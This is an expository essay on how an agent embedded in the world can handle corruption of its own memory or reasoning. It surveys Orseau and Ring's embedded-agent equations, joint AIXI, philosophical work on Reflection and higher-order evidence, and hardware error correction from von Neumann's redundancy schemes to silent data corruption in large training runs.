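$$\rho^{*}(m)=\sum_{q}w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,q_t=m}\gamma_t$$

Each q is a possible world with prior weight w_q, and q_t is the memory it produces at step t. The discount γ_t gives later steps less weight, and Γ is the sum of the discounts. A world therefore counts for more if it produces the memory m often or early.

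Suppose the discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1, and the agent initially considers two worlds equally likely. In the honest world, m would appear only at step 3. In the other, something resets the memory to m at every step. So m has a probability of 1/8 in the honest world and 1 in the resetting world, and the agent ends up assigning a probability of 8/9 to the world where something is resetting its memory.

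An agent choosing an action faces a regress. To evaluate the action, it has to simulate the choices its future self will make, but that future self will not know its own past and will have to simulate every past that could have led to its memory. Orseau and Ring stop the regress by treating all possible sequences of past actions as equally likely.

A memory containing a random-looking string of L binary digits could come from a world that faithfully stores the agent's actions or from a frozen world that always shows the same string. Only one of the 2^L possible action sequences would produce the string in the faithful world, so that world contributes about 2^−L, which the discount for step L reduces further. The frozen world also contributes about 2^−L, because a program that prints a random string has to contain the string, but the discount doesn't reduce this contribution because the string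 appears at every step. An agent using this formula would therefore lean towards the frozen world, though the difference nearly disappears if the discounts shrink as slowly as possible. Orseau and Ring suspect that there is no perfect way to assign such probabilities.

### An agent that the world computes

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* removes the remaining separation between agent and world in two steps. First, Orseau and Ring let the world change the agent's code and memory, which together make up its policy π, while a perfect outside machine still runs the policy. Such an agent could predict that engineers will give it new sensors or more efficient code, which AIXI cannot predict even in principle. However, no reward-seeking agent can match every other agent in all worlds, even in the long run, because for any agent there is a world that always gives a reward of 0 to that agent's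 code and 1 to any other.

In the second step, the world also runs the agent. The definition of the best agent is then

$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi_1\in\Pi^{\tilde l}}V(\pi_1),\qquad V(\pi_{<t})=\sum_{\pi_t\in\Pi}\rho(\pi_t\mid\pi_{<t})\,\big[\gamma_t\,u(\pi_{1:t})+V(\pi_{1:t})\big]$$

- π₁ is the program that the designers install, and Π^l̃ is the set of programs no longer than l̃ bits, the most the designers are prepared to write.
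- π_t is the agent's complete state at step t, including its code and memory, and Π is the set of all such states. π_{<t} is the sequence of states before step t, and π_{1:t} is the sequence up to and including it.
- ρ(π_t | π_{<t}) is the probability that the world turns the earlier states into π_t.
- u is the utility of the sequence so far, from 0 to 1, and γ_t is the discount for step t.
- V is the expected value of everything still to come, and the arg max picks the starting program for which it is highest.

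The equation does not represent actions and observations separately. When the agent moves an arm or sees a light, that is part of how one state leads to the next. The probability ρ covers the agent's own computation as well as any heat, radiation or intruder that interferes with it.

*Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (Leuenberger, 2017) writes V more simply as the expected value of the sum of γ_t u(π_t), so utility depends only on the current state. Leuenberger applies the equation to people, with π_t describing someone's brain. If the visual cortex is damaged, experience changes even though the eyes send the same signals. The damage would appear in a sequence of brain states but not in a list of sensory inputs.

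This example applies the equation to hardware faults. Suppose the discounts for successive steps are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1. A fast program earns 1 per step, but at each step the hardware may corrupt it permanently, and from then on it earns nothing. A careful program uses a fifth of its effort for checking and repair, so it earns 0.8 per step and always survives, which makes its total value 0.8. If the fast program survives each step with probability s, its value is s/2 + s²/4 + … = s/(2 − s). This is 0.82 when the chance of corruption per step is 10%, slightly better than the careful program, but only 0.67 when the chance is 20%. The two programs are equally valuable when the chance is one in nine.

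Orseau and Ring illustrate this view with a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. The agent begins as a square patch of cells and earns utility as long as one pattern inside it, its "heart", stays intact. Moving patterns from outside can destroy the heart, so a good starting patch must avoid them. After the first few steps, there may be no clear edge between the patch and its surroundings. The patch also need not contain the utility function, since the designers can use the function to choose the patch and then leave it out.

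### The designer outside the world

The equation covers every kind of hardware interference because it assumes almost nothing, but Wyeth and Hutter criticize it for assuming so little. A designer needs to know ρ to apply it. In the example of the fast and careful programs, ρ reduced to one survival probability. For a real computer, it would include the physics of the memory cells and the behaviour of anyone who might attack them. Orseau and Ring admit that they "greatly lack insight" into ρ. Even a designer who knew ρ would learn only which program is best, not how that program ought to reason about a suspicious memory, and in the cellular automaton the best patch might not reason at all.

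A second objection is that something still has to perform the arg max. Demski and Garrabrant call AIXI dualistic partly because it is uncomputable, and so made of more powerful stuff than the computable worlds it considers. Orseau and Ring's chosen agent is an ordinary program, but the dualism has moved to the idealised designer, who compares all the starting programs from outside and has all the power that AIXI had.

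Orseau and Ring come close to conceding this when they write that only those who define the initial program exercise genuine choice, and that these programmers are also part of the world. The designer's position is the right one for an engineer deciding how much error checking to build into a system. But an agent already running cannot choose a better π₁. If it suspects that something has altered its memory, it needs a way to decide what to do next, and the equation does not provide one.

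### Joint AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter make a much smaller change. In joint AIXI, the programs that describe possible worlds no longer take actions as input, but print the whole history, actions included. If ξ(x) is the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x, joint AIXI predicts the next percept e_t after history h and action a_t by

$$\xi(e_t\mid h\,a_t)=\frac{\xi(h\,a_t\,e_t)}{\xi(h\,a_t)}$$

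It then plans as AIXI does, using these predictions. Because each program also predicts the actions, an action counts as evidence about which program is correct. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as a kind of evidential decision theory.

Suppose the robot at the nuclear site gives a 10% probability to a program in which radiation is disturbing it and 90% to one without radiation. It opens a valve 90% of the time in the first program and 1% of the time in the second. When it considers opening the valve, its probability of radiation given that action rises to 0.09/(0.09 + 0.009), or about 91%. AIXI would not treat its own action as evidence and would update only on what followed.

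This makes joint AIXI's learning depend on how well its programs predict its actions, which can cause trouble even in a trivial world. Wyeth and Hutter consider one in which each action is 0 or 1 and the percept is the same digit. AIXI has no difficulty there, because one of its programs copies its input. That program does not predict the actions, so it is right at every step whatever they are. The total probability AIXI assigns to the true percepts therefore never falls below the copying program's initial weight, which limits AIXI's total prediction error.

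Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. Its programs must also print the actions, so a program that models the copying correctly can still lose weight by predicting the actions badly. Wyeth and Hutter use an earlier result on sequence prediction to show that, for some sequence of actions, the product over all steps of the probabilities joint AIXI gives to the correct percepts shrinks to zero. It never becomes reliably confident that the next percept will match, however long it observes the copying.

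An adversary has to pick that sequence, and no program can generate it. Wyeth and Hutter allow for an adversary because joint AIXI's own actions are also uncomputable, so none of the programs it considers describes it correctly. Since little else is known about the actions, they assume the worst case. They point out that joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself, so it may still behave well in practice. An intruder who overrode its actions with a deterministic program could not produce the sequence either.

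Part of the problem is that joint AIXI's probabilities can add up to less than 1, the shortfall that Martin and colleagues interpreted as the chance of death. Normalisation removes the shortfall by dividing each probability by their sum. If joint AIXI gives 0.6 to one digit and 0.1 to the other, normalisation turns the 0.6 into 0.6/0.7, or about 0.86. With this change, Wyeth and Hutter prove that in any deterministic computable world, the probability of the correct next percept approaches 1, even if an adversary chooses every action. They doubt that this extends to worlds with an element of chance, but the question is open.

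An agent that always normalises its predictions to sum to 1 can no longer represent its own death as missing probability, a drawback the theorems do not measure. It could still expect a permanent state with no reward.

Unlike AIXI, joint AIXI can thus represent something in the world that distorts its actions. However, it cannot represent a fault in its planning, because it still takes a maximum over its later actions and none of the programs it considers can affect that calculation.

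### Agents that predict themselves

Several other frameworks deal with joint AIXI's difficulty by making the agent able to describe itself correctly. One uses a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what a program will probably output, even if that program also consults the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when a definite answer would make itself false. If both the agent and its possible worlds can use the oracle, the agent is no more powerful than those worlds. Its hypotheses then include its own behaviour, and it doesn't need to treat its actions as an adversary's.

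Wyeth and Hutter think highly of this approach, partly because a computer with unlimited time can approximate one such oracle ever more closely. Their main reservation is that the agent still has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how it would treat improvements to itself. The agent can represent another agent predicting it, but the standard version does not model corrupted computation.

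Self-AIXI is uncertain about both its own policy and its environment, and plans only one step ahead. It could learn from its past behaviour that it tends to misbehave in certain rooms. But it treats its policy and its environment as independent, and Wyeth and Hutter show that an agent that does this predicts percepts essentially as AIXI does. If the robot finds itself opening a valve, Self-AIXI updates its beliefs about its policy but not its estimate of the radiation in the room, because it can represent a change in its behaviour but can't represent the world as the cause.

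*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, from November 2025, also has agents predict their own actions together with their percepts. It mainly studies groups of agents that learn about one another. An agent that knows others reason similarly can treat its own choice as evidence about theirs, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma between twins. This permits forms of cooperation that agents separate from their world cannot reach. Embedding here means that other agents can predict the agent, and the framework does not set out to address whether something might damage it.

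*The World Is Bigger!* (December 2025) is closer to Orseau and Ring in form. It models the agent as an automaton, a simple machine that moves between states, running inside a universal computer along with everything else. However large the agent is, the computer around it is larger, so the agent can never finish learning and has to keep adapting. The paper proves that such an automaton is equivalent to an agent interacting with a partly hidden environment with infinitely many states. This captures the limits of a finite agent, but the equivalence also restores the ordinary boundary, where the world affects the agent only through its observations.

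## The view that an agent should doubt its own reasoning

An agent that suspects something has altered its memory or calculations has to decide how far to trust its earlier conclusions, and Orseau and Ring's equation gives it no way to do so. Philosophers have studied the same problem in people since the 1980s. Their examples involve drugs, lost sleep and thin air, which, like hardware faults, change a person's conclusions without giving any reason for the new ones.

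### Trusting a later self

Epistemologists measure belief by credence, a number from 0 (certain that something is false) to 1 (certain that it is true). In "Belief and the Will" (1984), Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule, called Reflection, for how people should treat their own future credences:

$$Cr_0(A\mid Cr_1(A)=r)=r$$

If a person supposes that she will later believe A to degree r, then on that supposition she should believe A to degree r now. If she does not know what she will believe, her credence now should be the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who is equally likely to end up 90% or 50% confident of rain should be 70% confident now.

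Briggs (2009) collects the main counterexamples to Reflection in *Distorted Reflection*. In David Christensen's (1991), a drug makes people 99% confident that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it, Reflection implies that you should already be 99% confident that you can fly. In William Talbott's (1991), you are eating spaghetti and know that you will later forget this meal, remembering only that you have spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection implies that you should be 10% confident that you are eating spaghetti, even with the plate in front of you.

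Frank Arntzenius (2003) imagined monks who take you to Shangri-La through the mountains or by sea, depending on a coin toss. If you go by sea, they will replace your memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. Suppose you go through the mountains. When you arrive, you will be only 50% confident that you came that way, even though the monks never touched your memory, because you would have the same memories if you had come by sea. Orseau and Ring's agents face the same difficulty with forged histories.

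Van Fraassen (1995) remarked that most such examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresaw that the sirens' song would impair his judgement. Reflection still seemed hard to give up, because a bookmaker can offer anyone who violates it a series of bets that is certain to lose them money. Suppose you are 50% confident that you will take the flying drug and 1% confident that you can fly. The bookmaker pays you 1 cent for a ticket worth $1 if you can fly, and the sale is cancelled if you don't take the drug. Once you have taken it, you will gladly buy the ticket back for 99 cents, losing 98 cents. You also accept an even bet that pays you 49 cents if you take the drug and costs you 49 cents if you don't, so you lose 49 cents overall in either case.

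Briggs replies that these bets reveal self-doubt rather than incoherence. You lose because you may later accept a bet that you now think is foolish, and if you might be drugged, you are right to expect that.

Briggs therefore restricts Reflection to people who are certain of two things: that their future evidence will be true, and that they will respond to it by conditionalization. This is the standard rule for updating beliefs, on which your credence in A after learning E equals your earlier credence in A on the supposition of E. Hardly anyone can be certain of both, so Briggs derives a second principle that allows for error:

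$$Cr_0(A\mid Cr_1(A)=r)=r-D_r$$

$$D_r=\sum_{W}\big[r-Cr_0(A\mid W)\big]\,Cr_0(W\mid Cr_1(A)=r)$$

Each W combines one body of evidence you might have by then with the fact that your credence has become r. The bracket is the amount by which r exceeds the credence you now think W supports, and D_r is the average excess.

In one of Briggs's examples, adapted from Patrick Maher, a magician tells you how a coin landed. You are 90% certain that he knows, but he is so persuasive that you will believe him completely. If he announces heads, there is a 90% chance that he knows, a 5% chance that he guessed correctly and a 5% chance that he guessed wrongly. Your later credence will be 1 when it should be 0.95, so D_r is 0.05. Your present credence in heads, on the supposition that you will become certain of it, should therefore be 0.95. In the case of the flying drug, D_r cancels the whole effect, so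 learning that you will believe you can fly leaves your present credence unchanged.

The principle follows from the axioms of probability, so it doesn't determine how large the distortion is. To work that out, you already have to know what each body of evidence supports and how likely you are to misjudge it. D_r is also an average, so it can be zero even though each of your judgements is poor, if you expect to overrate evidence as much as you underrate it.

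Other repairs deal with lost information. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, proposes deferring to what your later self would believe if she also had your current evidence. The forgetful diner would agree that the meal was spaghetti if someone reminded her of it. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, adds a backward-looking principle for changes that make a person's beliefs worse, which better fits an agent whose memory may already have been damaged.

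### A warning about one's own reasoning

Reflection deals with damage that a person foresees, but a person may also be warned after reaching a conclusion. *Higher-Order Evidence* (Christensen 2010) describes a hospital doctor who prescribes a treatment. A nurse then tells him that he has been awake for 36 hours. His lack of sleep is not evidence about the patient's illness, yet he should be less confident of the diagnosis until he has rechecked it. The nurse's report is higher-order evidence, which is evidence about how reliable one's own reasoning is rather than about the question itself.

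The best-known example comes from Adam Elga. *An Accuracy Based Approach to Higher Order Evidence* (Schoenfield 2018) gives a version in which a pilot called Aisha calculates from her gauges and maps that she has enough fuel to reach Hawaii. Her evidence supports this to degree 0.99. She then notices that she is flying high enough to risk hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that impairs reasoning but leaves the pilot feeling clear-headed. Pilots who do such calculations at that altitude are right only half the time.

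Christensen uses another example to show how this differs from an ordinary reason for doubt. A scientist will read an instrument on Monday, and a certain reading would strongly support her hypothesis. If a power surge were to spoil the instrument that morning, the reading would be worthless, and she can see this on Sunday as well as on Monday. Suppose instead that someone puts a drug in her Monday coffee that impairs her judgement of explanations. On Sunday, she should think that if the reading appears, her hypothesis is very likely true, whether or not she will have been drugged. On Monday, if she knows about the drug, she should not be confident of the hypothesis even after seeing the reading. The surge corrupts an input to her reasoning, like the hair dryer aimed at the greenhouse thermometer, while the drug corrupts the reasoning itself.

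The effect of such evidence depends on who has it. A colleague on the ground who gets the same gauge readings by radio has no reason to lose confidence because Aisha is short of oxygen. But Aisha has to set aside reasons she still has, which Christensen calls bracketing. If she could rely on them fully, she could argue that the gauges show enough fuel, that she concluded this, and that she must therefore be immune to hypoxia. Christensen imagines an experiment in which drugged people use the same argument to defend absurd answers to logic puzzles.

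### How far confidence should fall

Suppose that calculations like Aisha's are right 99% of the time when her reasoning is sound and 50% of the time when it is impaired, and that a warning makes impairment 50% likely. The chance that her conclusion is right is then

$$0.5\times0.99+0.5\times0.50=0.745$$

Calibrationists hold that the agent's confidence should be 74.5%. In Schoenfield's version of the case, the overall success rate at that altitude is 50%, so on their view her confidence should fall to 50%.

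The answer depends on both how likely the impairment is and what it does. Christensen's logic-puzzle drug affects 80% of people, and those it affects almost always choose a wrong answer. The last column below treats "almost always" as "always".

| Chance of impairment | If impaired reasoning is right half the time | If impaired reasoning is always wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.1% | 89.1% |
| 50% | 74.5% | 49.5% |
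| 80% | 59.8% | 19.8% |
| 100% | 50% | 0% |

If a person's confidence in her answer to a yes-or-no question falls below 50%, she should believe the opposite answer. Christensen reports that philosophers disagree widely about the puzzle drug. Some think confidence should be no higher than 20%, while others think someone who reasoned correctly should stay fully confident.

Matching her confidence to what she thinks it would be rational to believe can give Aisha a different answer from matching it to how often she is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Evidence* discusses an example. Chloe looks at a clock with no markings, whose minute hand jumps from one minute to the next. The hand is at 20, but she cannot distinguish neighbouring positions perfectly. Suppose it is rational to give probability 0.5 to the true position and 0.25 to each neighbour, so Chloe gives 0.5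 to 20. But she thinks the hand may be at 19 or 21, and in either case the rational probability for 20 would be only 0.25. Her estimate of the rational probability for 20 is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.375. Lowering her confidence to match would move her away from the rational answer. By the standard of reliability, her confidence is already right, because a position that she gives 0.5 should turn out to be correct half the time. Some philosophers reject the example because they deny that anyone can be rationally uncertain about what her own evidence is or what it supports.

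### The case for keeping the conclusion

Suppose Aisha's evidence guarantees that she has enough fuel. It still guarantees this after she learns about the altitude, because a fact about the pilot does not make the arithmetic invalid. If rationality requires her to believe what her evidence guarantees, she should still believe that she has enough fuel, and suspending judgement would break a rule of rationality.

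Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, considers several ways to avoid this conflict. The rule could include an exception for people who may be impaired. But a person could get evidence that she applies the exception badly, so the exception would need its own exception. Ranking the rules leads to a similar regress, because she could have reason to doubt her grasp of the ranking. A single rule covering every possible situation would stop the regress, but it would be too complex for anyone to grasp. It would also be immune to self-doubt, and if one rule can be immune, the ordinary rule for calculating fuel could be too.

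Christensen had discussed such an all-purpose rule and thought it would hide a conflict between ideals. Keeping promises could still matter in its own right even if a rule always struck the best balance between that and relieving suffering. Similarly, Aisha may be right to lower her confidence and still fall short of an ideal, because doing so would keep her from believing what her evidence supports.

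Lasonen-Aarnio concludes that Aisha should remain confident about the fuel while doubting that her reasoning was sound. This avoids the regress, but Sophie Horowitz pointed out a strange consequence in 2014. If Aisha makes ten such calculations at high altitude and stays 99% confident of each, she should expect 9.9 of the ten to be right. Without checking any fuel tanks, she could then conclude from this record that altitude does not affect her.

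Titelbaum, in *Rationality's Fixed Point* (2015), argues instead that doubt about what the evidence supports is itself a mistake. He starts from the common view that akrasia, holding an attitude that you believe to be irrational, is always irrational. Suppose that rationality requires you to hold a certain belief but also permits you to think that this belief is forbidden. If you think so, you are either akratic because you hold the belief or irrational because you lack it, so rationality cannot both require the belief and permit you to think it forbidden. Titelbaum generalises this to the claim that mistakes about what rationality requires are always failures of rationality, however persuasive the evidence for them. If two equally capable people assess the same evidence and disagree, whoever assessed it correctly should keep their conclusion.

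This conclusion helps an impaired pilot less than it may seem to. Titelbaum limits it to truths that one can know by reasoning alone, so Aisha could still rationally hold a false belief about what the gauges showed. He also says he is evaluating states of mind rather than giving advice, so his argument could count against lowered confidence without implying that she should fly on. *It's OK to Make Mistakes* (2017) opposes the thesis itself, starting from the platitude that a rational belief about any subject can be false.

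Christensen replies to such views that even a perfect reasoner can get misleading evidence that she is impaired, and that her perfection does not entitle her to ignore it. If a patient's drug dose depended on the answer to the logic puzzle, even a person who happened to be immune would be wrong to write the prescription without asking someone else to check the answer. Philosophers still disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists Eyal Tal's (2021) defence of keeping the conclusion and Nick Leonard's (2020) argument that there is no determinate answer to what Aisha should believe.

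### The best response and the best plan

Schoenfield argues for lowering confidence but first concedes that a pilot who wants her beliefs to be as accurate as possible should, before the flight, hope that she will respond to the fuel evidence correctly and ignore the warning. This is because the evidence supports its conclusion to degree 0.99 whether or not she is short of oxygen.

However, an agent can plan to respond correctly and still fail. Schoenfield compares two holiday plans. Going to the moon would be more exciting than going camping, but planning to go to the moon would probably lead to a week of moping at home. Similarly, if Aisha plans to trust her evidence, she will trust whatever she thinks it shows, and when she is impaired, what she thinks it shows is wrong half the time.

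A simple accuracy score makes the difference measurable. Suppose Aisha has confidence x in her conclusion. She scores 1 − (1 − x)² if it is true and 1 − x² if it is false, so 1 is a perfect score. If her conclusions are right with probability r, her expected score is

$$r\,[1-(1-x)^2]+(1-r)\,[1-x^2]$$

This is highest when x = r. Schoenfield proves the same result for every strictly proper score, meaning one on which expected accuracy, calculated from any set of probabilities, is highest for that same set. With r = 0.745, the expected scores are as follows.

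| What Aisha does | Expected score |
|---|---|
| Succeeds in believing what the evidence supports, with confidence 0.99 | 0.990 |
| Plans to have confidence 0.99 in whatever she concludes | 0.750 |
| Plans to have confidence 0.745 in whatever she concludes | 0.810 |
| Plans to disregard her calculation and stay at 0.5 | 0.750 |

In this case, ignoring the warning and discarding the calculation are equally bad, because 0.99 and 0.5 are equally far from 0.745.

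Defenders of the original conclusion can accept these numbers but reply that a useful plan is not the same as a belief that the evidence supports. *Best Laid Plans*, a later article on accuracy arguments, identifies the disputed assumption that the rational plan is the one that would make a person most accurate if she succeeded in following it. That assumption suits someone who is certain to follow her plan, but not a designer choosing a policy for a machine that will follow it only as well as its hardware allows.

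### When the doubt is impaired too

Lowering one's confidence also takes reasoning, which may itself be faulty. In 1739 David Hume argued that correcting each judgement for possible error, and then correcting the correction, would eventually leave no belief at all. Suppose Aisha thinks there is a 10% chance that she made a mistake in the discounting, and would give her conclusion a 50% chance of being right if she had. Her confidence falls from 74.5% to 0.9 × 0.745 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 72%. If she applies the same doubt to that step, it falls to about 70%, and after twenty rounds it is about 53%.

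The arithmetic is right, but it rests on the doubtful assumption that doubting a correction always means lowering one's confidence again. A mistake in discounting could have made 74.5% too low as easily as too high. If she expects these errors to balance, further rounds of doubt will not change the figure.

A more serious problem is that the fault that impairs an agent's reasoning could also prevent it from discounting that reasoning. Schoenfield assumes that hypoxia leaves Aisha able to discount and sets other cases aside, but the same scoring method can be applied to them. Suppose that Aisha stays at 99% whenever she is impaired. A plan to lower her confidence to 74.5% then takes effect only when her reasoning was sound. The plan's expected score is 0.72, worse than the 0.75 for ignoring the warning.

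The two plans are equally good if impairment prevents the discounting two times in three. Even then, Aisha could do better by planning a smaller reduction, to about 87%, because being able to discount is some evidence that she is not impaired. Self-doubt is therefore most useful when the faults that spoil the original reasoning usually don't affect the discounting. If a computer runs both calculations on one defective chip, the fault may spoil both.

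The rule that evidence of error should lower confidence can also be applied to itself. Titelbaum recounts that Elga argued for giving weight to the opinions of equally capable people who disagree, then found that many such people disagreed with him about that. By his own rule, it seemed, he should become less confident in the rule. But if he dropped it, their disagreement would no longer be a reason to have dropped it. In 2010, Elga proposed exempting the rule from its own scope. Christensen argued in 2013 and 2021 that a person should keep following the rule even when she has good reason to doubt it, which means accepting a little akrasia. Will Fleisher (2021) and others think the right attitude to such a rule is something other than belief.

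In some cases no answer is stable. Egan and Elga (2005) describe a traveller who is always wrong about which way to turn, even after correcting for his record. He can avoid error by having no opinion. But suppose he also knows that whenever he has no opinion, the right way is left. If he concludes from this that he should turn left, he is wrong again.

### What has to stay trusted

Aisha could reach 74.5% only because she had figures for how likely she was to be impaired and how well impaired pilots reason, and could still reason well enough to combine them. Both figures came from other pilots' records. Christensen's doctor could likewise use his own record of diagnoses after sleepless nights. An agent under deliberate attack may have no such record, and accident rates are a poor substitute. Whether an AI system could notice that it needed these figures is a separate, empirical question.

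The third requirement limits how far self-doubt can spread. If a person doubted all of her reasoning at once, she would also have to doubt the reasoning that led her to doubt it. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes two versions of the rule for setting reasons aside, distinguished by Katia Vavova and Christensen. The first requires a person to give up a belief unless she has independent grounds to trust the reasoning behind it. This leads to general scepticism, because she eventually runs out of independent grounds. The second requires her to give up the belief only if she has independent grounds to think the reasoning went wrong. Under this version, a pilot doubts her fuel calculation when she sees the altimeter, but not just because she cannot prove that her mind is working.

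The second version avoids scepticism but does not protect against a fault that produces no noticeable signs. It also works only if the fault cannot affect the agent's grounds for doubt. Christensen considers a person who remembers how she judged the evidence before taking a drug and uses that memory to check her present judgement. This works unless the drug can also alter memories. If it can, even a vivid and accurate memory does not justify confidence, and she would need someone else to do the check.

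## The view that hardware should be made reliable

Computer engineers usually check for hardware errors from outside the agent. A second machine repeats a calculation, or extra bits in memory show that a stored number has changed, and the agent need not know that anything happened. If such methods make errors rare enough, theorists can go back to assuming that the agent is intact.

If the chance of corruption is only one in a million per step, for example, the fast program that earns 1 until a fault corrupts it is worth 0.999998. The designer then has no reason to write the careful program, which is worth 0.8.

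The same reasoning applies to any agent. If utility runs from 0 to 1 and the chance of a fault ever affecting the agent is at most δ, whatever the agent does, then faults can change the expected utility of any policy by at most δ. The policy that would be best on perfect hardware might lose δ to faults while another policy gains δ, so at worst it falls 2δ short of the best policy for the real hardware.

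For this to work, δ has to be small for every policy, but a robot can raise δ by walking into a radioactive room. δ also has to be small compared with the stakes. If the scale from 0 to 1 includes a catastrophe a million times worse than an ordinary mistake, then a δ of one in a million can do as much harm as an ordinary mistake.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

In 1952, when computers still used vacuum tubes, the mathematician John von Neumann gave lectures on whether a machine can compute reliably if every one of its parts sometimes fails. They were published in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*.

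One of von Neumann's examples is a memory cell that stores a bit by passing it around a loop. If each pass flips the bit with probability ε, the bit is still correct after s passes with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2ε)^s. With ε at 1%, that is only 57% after 100 passes. Von Neumann called such an output irrelevant rather than incorrect, because it hardly depends on the input any more.

His remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority answer. If each copy errs with probability p, the majority is wrong when exactly two copies err or when all three do:

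$$3p^2(1-p)+p^3=3p^2-2p^3$$

An error rate of 1% falls to about 0.03% if the voter is sound and the copies err independently.

Suppose first that the voter itself gives the wrong output with probability ε. The overall error rate is then

$$\varepsilon+(1-2\varepsilon)(3p^2-2p^3)$$

If the voter errs 1% of the time, as each copy does, the whole system errs 1.03% of the time, slightly more often than a single copy with no voter. If the voter errs once in 100,000 times, the system's error rate is 0.031%. Triplication is therefore worthwhile only when the voter is much more reliable than the machines it compares, which is easiest to achieve when the voter is much simpler than they are.

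Now suppose the voter is perfect, but a tenth of each copy's errors have a shared cause, such as a drop in the power supply, that makes all three copies wrong at once. Each copy still errs 1% of the time, but the majority errs about 0.12% of the time, four times as often as the formula predicts. Most of those majority errors come from the shared cause, so adding a fourth and fifth copy would hardly help.

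To keep the mathematics manageable, von Neumann assumed that parts fail independently. He called this assumption unrealistic but did not attempt the more realistic calculation. A part's chance of failing can depend on its inputs, its history and its surroundings, and it can differ from one part to the next.

Even when errors are independent, von Neumann's method requires reliable parts and a great many of them. Voting at every step keeps errors under control only if each part errs less than one time in six, and the construction he could prove to work requires an error rate below 0.73%. That construction also triples the number of parts for every step in the longest chain of operations, so a chain of 160 steps would need more parts than there are electrons in the universe.

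A scheme that needs less hardware carries each signal on a bundle of wires. The signal counts as "yes" if at least 93% of the wires are active and "no" if at most 7% are. Von Neumann considered a computer with 2,500 tubes, each of which makes a mistake in one operation out of 200. To run for eight hours between errors, it would need about 14,000 wires in each bundle. With a quarter more wires, it would be 1,600 times as reliable. He judged the scheme impractical with the technology of his time. Modern transistors fail so rarely that designers need far less redundancy.

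### Error correction in memory

Stored information needs continual repair as well as redundancy, because information stored anywhere during a computation decays (Gács, 1986). *Reliable Computation in Computing Systems Designed from Unreliable Components* (1968) showed that a computer made entirely of unreliable parts can work reliably on information in stable memories, though one of its two models of failure again assumed that failures are independent.

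Keeping three copies of everything would triple the size of a memory. In 1950 Richard Hamming of Bell Labs published a code that protects four data bits with only three extra bits. The seven bits occupy positions 1 to 7. The data, say 1011, goes in positions 3, 5, 6 and 7, and check bits go in positions 1, 2 and 4. The memory sets each check bit so that a certain group of positions contains an even number of 1s. In this example, the stored word is 0110011.

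| Check | Positions in the group | As stored | After position 6 flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0 1 0 1 (even) | 0 1 0 1 (even) |
| 2 | 2, 3, 6, 7 | 1 1 1 1 (even) | 1 1 0 1 (odd) |
| 4 | 4, 5, 6, 7 | 0 0 1 1 (even) | 0 0 0 1 (odd) |

When the bit at position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail, and their numbers add up to 6, the position of the wrong bit. This works for every position because each one belongs to exactly the checks whose numbers add up to its own. The memory then flips the bit back and continues operating.

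The code cannot correct two wrong bits. If positions 5 and 6 both flip, checks 1 and 2 fail, which indicates position 3, so the attempted repair flips a correct bit. Computer memory therefore uses an extended version with one more bit, which makes the total number of 1s even. After a single flip, the total is odd and the memory repairs the error. After two flips, the total is even but some of the other checks fail, so the memory reports an error it cannot repair. A common arrangement adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data.

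Three flips in one word can still pass unnoticed, because they make the total odd, just as a single flip does. To stop errors from building up, many systems regularly read through the memory and repair single flips, a process called scrubbing. If flips are random, scrubbing ten times as often makes double errors about ten times rarer.

Error-correcting memory guarantees only that a number is read back as it was written. If a faulty multiplication unit produces a wrong product, the memory computes check bits for the wrong number and preserves it.

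### How often hardware fails by itself

In 1979, Intel engineers Timothy May and Murray Woods traced memory errors to alpha particles from small amounts of radioactive material in the chips' packaging. A particle could change a stored bit without damaging the cell, so rewriting the bit corrected the error. Cosmic rays can have the same effect. Such errors closely resemble the random, short-lived faults that the theory of redundancy assumes.

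Silent data corruption is harder to deal with. Google's help page *Silent Data Corruption* gives the example of a processor that calculates 1 + 1 = 3 without raising an alarm. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) attributes such errors at Google to small manufacturing defects in individual processor cores, the units that run programs. Google and Facebook were both finding a few bad cores in every several thousand machines. *Silent data corruptions at scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes the same problem at Facebook, now Meta, and blames timing errors, variation in manufacturing, and wear. It says these faults recur more often and more consistently than those caused by particle strikes.

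A defective core breaks the independence assumption, because three runs on it may agree on the same wrong answer.

Such rates add up when a large model is trained on many chips. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 language models, lists 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs, or roughly one every three hours. About 78% had confirmed or suspected hardware causes. Most of the interruptions stopped the job, but software restarted it, so people had to intervene significantly only three times.

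Silent data corruption caused six of the interruptions, or one every nine days. At that rate, a single GPU would average one about every 400 years. An agent running on one chip could reasonably ignore that risk, but the people training the model could not. The real rate may be higher, since the count excludes undetected corruption.

Meta has since trained on more GPUs. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a job with about 32,000. Numerical errors and silent corruption interrupted it 37 times, and some of the interruptions took days to investigate. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion jumped by more than ten million. All 37 interruptions came from seven machines, whereas independent errors would have been scattered across the thousands in the job.

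In a training job on 100,000 GPUs, something fails every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole job takes up to ten minutes, which leaves only 44% of the time for training. Salpekar and colleagues raised this to 80% by restarting only the group of GPUs that contains the fault while the others continue. Engineers can evidently cope with frequent failures if they can detect them.

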